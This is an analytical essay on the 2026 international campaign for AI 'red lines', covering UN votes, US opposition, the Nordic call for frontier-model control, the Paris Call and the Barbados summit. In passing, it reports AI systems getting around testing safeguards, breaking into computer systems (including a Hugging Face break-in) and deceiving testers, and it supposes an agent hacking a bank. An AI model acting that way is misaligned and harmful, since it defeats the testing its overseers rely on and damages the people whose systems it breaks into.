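The United States requested a vote on the appointment of the UN's artificial intelligence panel to register its objection, and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined it, while America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. AP (2026) quoted the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace as saying that her government would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence in pursuit of "controlled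 surveillance societies".

The campaign cites the UNESCO recommendation as evidence that governments agree in rejecting mass surveillance. Lovelace also disapproves of mass surveillance, but she sees it as a reason to keep the UN away from AI. China approved the UNESCO text without ending its own mass surveillance, so its approval would hardly change her mind.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This removed some doubt left by his September 2025 speech to the Security Council about whether he objected to all global governance or only to centralised control. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he said the administration had stated this position many times. He complained that forums such as the Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He also argued that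 policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

That last argument was well chosen for Delhi. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, said on the podcast Global Dispatches that some developing countries had suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, and wondered whether they were facing another nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

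The campaign's organisers put that same treaty first in their list of successes. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires every other party to forgo nuclear weapons. A diplomat from a country with no frontier AI developers could reasonably take it as a warning that a limit on advanced AI would favour the countries that have them. However, Dwan saw a new and growing consensus that governments should discuss AI safety and risk management, so this suspicion may be weakening.

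Governments do not seem to have endorsed any red lines at the Delhi summit. The campaign's organisers would have had every reason to announce an endorsement, but their account of its progress mentions only a workshop they held there during the summit. Global Partners Digital warned afterwards that AI governance was "drifting into a void".

### The scientific panel

The campaign has supporters on the UN panel. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the call, co-chairs the panel, and Maria Ressa, who announced the call at the UN, is a member. Song Haitao is also a member, and he heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is presumably the Shanghai AI Research Institute listed among the call's signatories.

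The panel's mandate is less helpful, because the General Assembly asked it to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Scientists with that task can more easily report that a model deceived its testers than recommend what governments should ban.

In a preliminary report in mid-2026, the panel warned that AI might do catastrophic damage, either on its own or through misuse, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. The panel added that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt to it. These warnings support the campaign's case for acting urgently, but a government can accept them and still prefer testing to a ban.

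The panel has also begun to publish thematic briefs, the format the organisers had hoped for. According to the Arabic-language news site Elbalad, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the first brief in September and invited outside experts, including staff of frontier AI laboratories, to contribute to the panel's work. One of the panel's papers argues for testing models in local languages, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A panel member said models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard that works in English may therefore fail in Haitian Creole, which is a practical problem for any red line.

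To show that scientists recognise red lines, the organisers cite a different publication in the FAQ, the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Bengio also chairs. They write that it recognised red lines as "an emerging governance concept", but this does not imply that scientists agree on any specific red line.

### The Geneva dialogue

At the opening of the Global Dialogue in July, Guterres asked for an agreement "worthy of global trust" that put safety first, especially the safety of children. He also asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He said machines can inform, "but humans must decide, and answer". This extends the principle of human control, which Biden and Xi accepted for nuclear weapons, to every kind of decision. Like them, Guterres did not define human control.

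Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. So many newcomers were unlikely to agree on a list of prohibitions at their first meeting.

Governments' later actions also suggest that they had no agreed list. The leaders who called for control of frontier models in September did not cite one. In November, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions on a common framework. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

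### The human rights version of the argument

Global Partners Digital went to Geneva with a version of the precedent argument that does not depend on earlier AI bans. Red lines, it argued, create no new obligations because they apply law that already exists. The reasoning has four steps:

1. International human rights law protects privacy, freedom of expression and equality.
2. It allows restrictions on these rights only if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate.
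3. Some AI systems can never pass that test, because the harm is inherent in their purpose and no safeguard would remove it.
4. Governments therefore already have a duty to stop such systems, and a red line states that duty explicitly.

The organisation applies this to biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems built to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It asked governments to commit to red lines as part of their human rights obligations, and asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to include the red lines in the official outcome.

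Citing human rights treaties has an advantage over citing the EU AI Act, because a government that resents European rules may have ratified the treaties itself. The campaign most needs the United States and China. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on privacy and free expression, but China, which signed it in 1998, has never ratified it.

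The third step is the most open to dispute. A government that scans faces in public will argue that this is necessary and proportionate, and a court would have to judge its programme case by case, as with the Council of Europe convention. A ban without exceptions would therefore add to existing law. Global Partners Digital also overstates the law when it says that human rights law binds companies as well as states. The treaties bind states, which then have to regulate companies, and the UN's principles on business and human rights are not binding.

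The argument is also hard to extend to frontier models. An AI system that can copy itself has not yet violated anyone's privacy or equality. The right to life arguably obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable dangers, which might include a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. But that duty usually lets governments choose the means, so they could meet it with licences and inspections instead of a ban.

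Participants at a Geneva event reached a similar view, according to the Global Network Initiative, a digital rights organisation. They wanted governments to base red lines on human rights law and to ban, or at least suspend, uses fundamentally incompatible with it. They also wanted affected communities to help decide where the lines should be.

No government has clearly adopted this argument. Several have accepted only its first step, that existing law applies to AI. The leaders behind the September call wrote that AI must be developed and used in line with international law, but did not conclude that the law already forbids any particular system.

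### Vance, Li Qiang and Pope Francis

The organisers write in the FAQ that US Vice President JD Vance, Chinese Premier Li Qiang and Pope Francis have voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI. They list this among developments since the call's launch, although Francis died five months before the launch. He did ask for a binding treaty on AI in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace.

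The claim about Vance is hard to reconcile with his record. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector", and the administration he serves has since rejected global governance of AI altogether. Vance may well have expressed concern about AI on other occasions, but that wouldn't mean he supports binding international rules. The organisers should support the claim with a quote from him or remove his name.

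Li is a more plausible example, because Chinese officials regularly ask for international rules. In the Security Council in September 2026, China's representative, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, according to the Russian technology site CNews. He also accused unnamed major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". But China's general support for rules does not commit it to binding limits on its own developers.

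### Trump's September and the White House accord

American opposition became harsher in September 2026, while several heads of AI companies were saying that development needed to slow down. President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. His objection goes further than Kratsios's, because someone who believes the danger is invented has no reason to agree to any limit. Kratsios mainly disputed the right of international bodies to govern AI, and a campaigner could answer him by proposing a direct agreement between governments.

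Yet on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. The Brussels Times described it as mainly about self-regulation. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

Outside auditors could be an improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which each company judges its own compliance. But the accord is voluntary, and its controls and audits still let a company build whatever it can supervise. For the campaign, the accord is mostly evidence that this administration will sign a safety text provided it is American and creates no legal duty.

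The administration did take part in some international discussions. It agreed to a dialogue with China, sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to a French meeting on AI risks in November, and planned to send a senior diplomat to a UN summit in Barbados two weeks later.

### Legislators who signed

Legislators outside the European Parliament have also signed the call as individuals, including Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron of the British House of Lords; Anna Ascani, a vice-president of the Italian Chamber of Deputies; and Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Their signatures do not commit any parliament or government. In their account of the call's achievements, the organisers mention contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries but no parliamentary resolution or government reply.

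Wiener is the most interesting of the four because he wrote the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The campaign wants governments to hold companies to their promises in a similar way, but on a larger scale. The governor signed the law a week after the call's launch, so it was not a response to the call.

### A call for control of frontier models

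On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the statement that comes closest to what the campaign had asked of willing countries. The full text is on the Finnish president's website. The call's 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. By November, 32 states had signed.

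The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing with independent evaluators before release. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The call does not use the term "red lines" or ask for any prohibition. Its thresholds, like those of the AI companies, depend on what a model can do. But crossing one would lead to a meeting, whereas a capability limit would stop the developer. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders did not specify the thresholds.

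The signatories could also easily have used the precedent argument, but didn't. Eight of the original 20 countries are EU members, which apply the AI Act's bans at home, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed as well. Yet the signatories do not mention the Act, the UNESCO recommendation or the Council of Europe convention. They ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" without naming any.

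The leaders justified the call by saying that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could move too fast to manage. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, similarly argued in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. These leaders seem to have considered the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents a better argument than any earlier ban.

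Støre took his precedent from outside AI, comparing the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The campaign's FAQ uses the same comparison for the body that would verify red lines. The comparison suits an inspection body better than a ban, because the agency's inspectors mostly visit legal reactors and fuel plants.

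Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on undisturbed. He argued that the EU and the United States could hold the leading developers to account now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion. He said executives who faced prison or fines in the billions would soon stop behaving irresponsibly.

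Spielkamp is probably right about the intrusions, which are illegal in most countries whoever or whatever carries them out. His proposal would do less about a dangerous model that has not yet broken any law, the case the Global Call is trying to cover. But his objection exposes a weakness in the precedent argument, because by insisting that AI is already subject to red lines, the campaign gives governments more reason to enforce those and postpone new ones.

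### The G7 and the Paris Call

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and named AI safety a priority. At the June summit in Évian, President Emmanuel Macron called for stronger international regulation, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). On 9 November, he followed up with a meeting of about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, which produced the Paris Call for AI security.

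The signatories want a common framework for evaluating models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository, strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

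Developers also promised to set up mechanisms for interrupting their systems. Of the reported commitments, this is the closest to one of the campaign's red lines, the ban on systems that humans cannot switch off. The red line is stricter because it would prohibit anyone from building such a system, while the promise covers only the developers who made it.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Two weeks later, in a video message to the Barbados summit quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that accepting the principles should be a condition of market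 access. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had proposed much the same way of enforcing red lines.

Macron also came closer than most leaders that autumn to demanding a new ban on civilian AI. He told the newspaper Les Echos that governments must ban uses that are a risk to children. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) also reports that he planned a European rule and would then press the Americans, Canadians and others to copy it.

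If that happened, a European rule would serve as a precedent for other countries, as the campaigners hope. For now it is an intention, which Macron announced together with a charter under which AI companies would accept the principle of audits and certification before children use their models. He based his case on the danger to children's mental health and did not rely on the EU's 2026 ban on AI-generated abuse material.

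The G20 was an unpromising route in 2026 because the United States held the presidency. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he will put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions.

### The Barbados summit

Guterres made his last major proposal on AI as secretary-general on 23 November, at a summit he hosted with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. He asked governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to put these measures into practice.

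None of these elements is a ban. Gill said before the summit that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. In WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres likewise argued for comparable assessments and common terminology, without assuming that one model would fit every country.

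Although the summit did not cover military AI, Guterres used it to repeat that governments should ban autonomous weapons, and he called the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable". Since he asks for bans when he wants them, he probably chose deliberately to ask for testing and oversight of frontier models rather than a ban. That choice may reflect what he thinks is right, or what he thinks governments will accept.

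Governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons did not agree in November 2026 to negotiate a binding treaty. They extended the talks to 2028, two years past the deadline Guterres had set for a ban.

Mottley was more forceful about civilian AI. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a switch to cut off access in an emergency. She wanted the right to shut off a purchased system to be a condition of sale. This condition resembles the campaign's rule on termination, but a small state could write it into its contracts without waiting for a treaty, provided the seller needed its business.

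Poorer countries also have a practical reason to put safety infrastructure before prohibitions. Gill cited World Bank figures that put the number of incident response teams at about 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. A government without such a team would struggle to detect or respond to a breach of a red line.

The two hosts issued the summit's closing appeal, and it was unclear which other governments would join it. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

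### The General Assembly and the deadline

On 24 November, the day after the Barbados summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a resolution on AI proposed by Russia. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to the Russian site 72news.

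The resolution supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and affirms that the UN should have the central role in discussing AI. It also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) adds that the resolution opposes a few countries and corporations monopolising AI, seeks wider access for developing countries and does not cover military uses. None of these reported provisions forbids a use, behaviour or capability of AI.

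The vote may still be some guide to the support campaigners can expect. In February, 117 countries had voted to appoint the scientific panel, but only 79 supported a resolution meant to help it work. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western governments objected most to the passages on sharing technology and development assistance. He is not a neutral source on their motives, and some governments probably just did not want to vote for a Russian text. If he is right, though, a resolution on red lines that promised developing countries access to AI could win many votes in the Assembly but lose those of the countries most interested in frontier safety.

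As of late November 2026, the call's deadline was almost certain to pass without the agreement it demands. The full Assembly is due to consider Russia's resolution in December, but adopting it would not open negotiations on red lines. The Norwegian and Finnish call is the closest to a joint statement by willing states, but its signatories only ask UN members to explore the idea of an institution and do not mention a treaty.

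The next opportunities are all in 2027: the second Global Dialogue in May, Britain's G20 presidency, and Guterres's target date for the risk framework in November. Guterres will have left office by then, but he has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.
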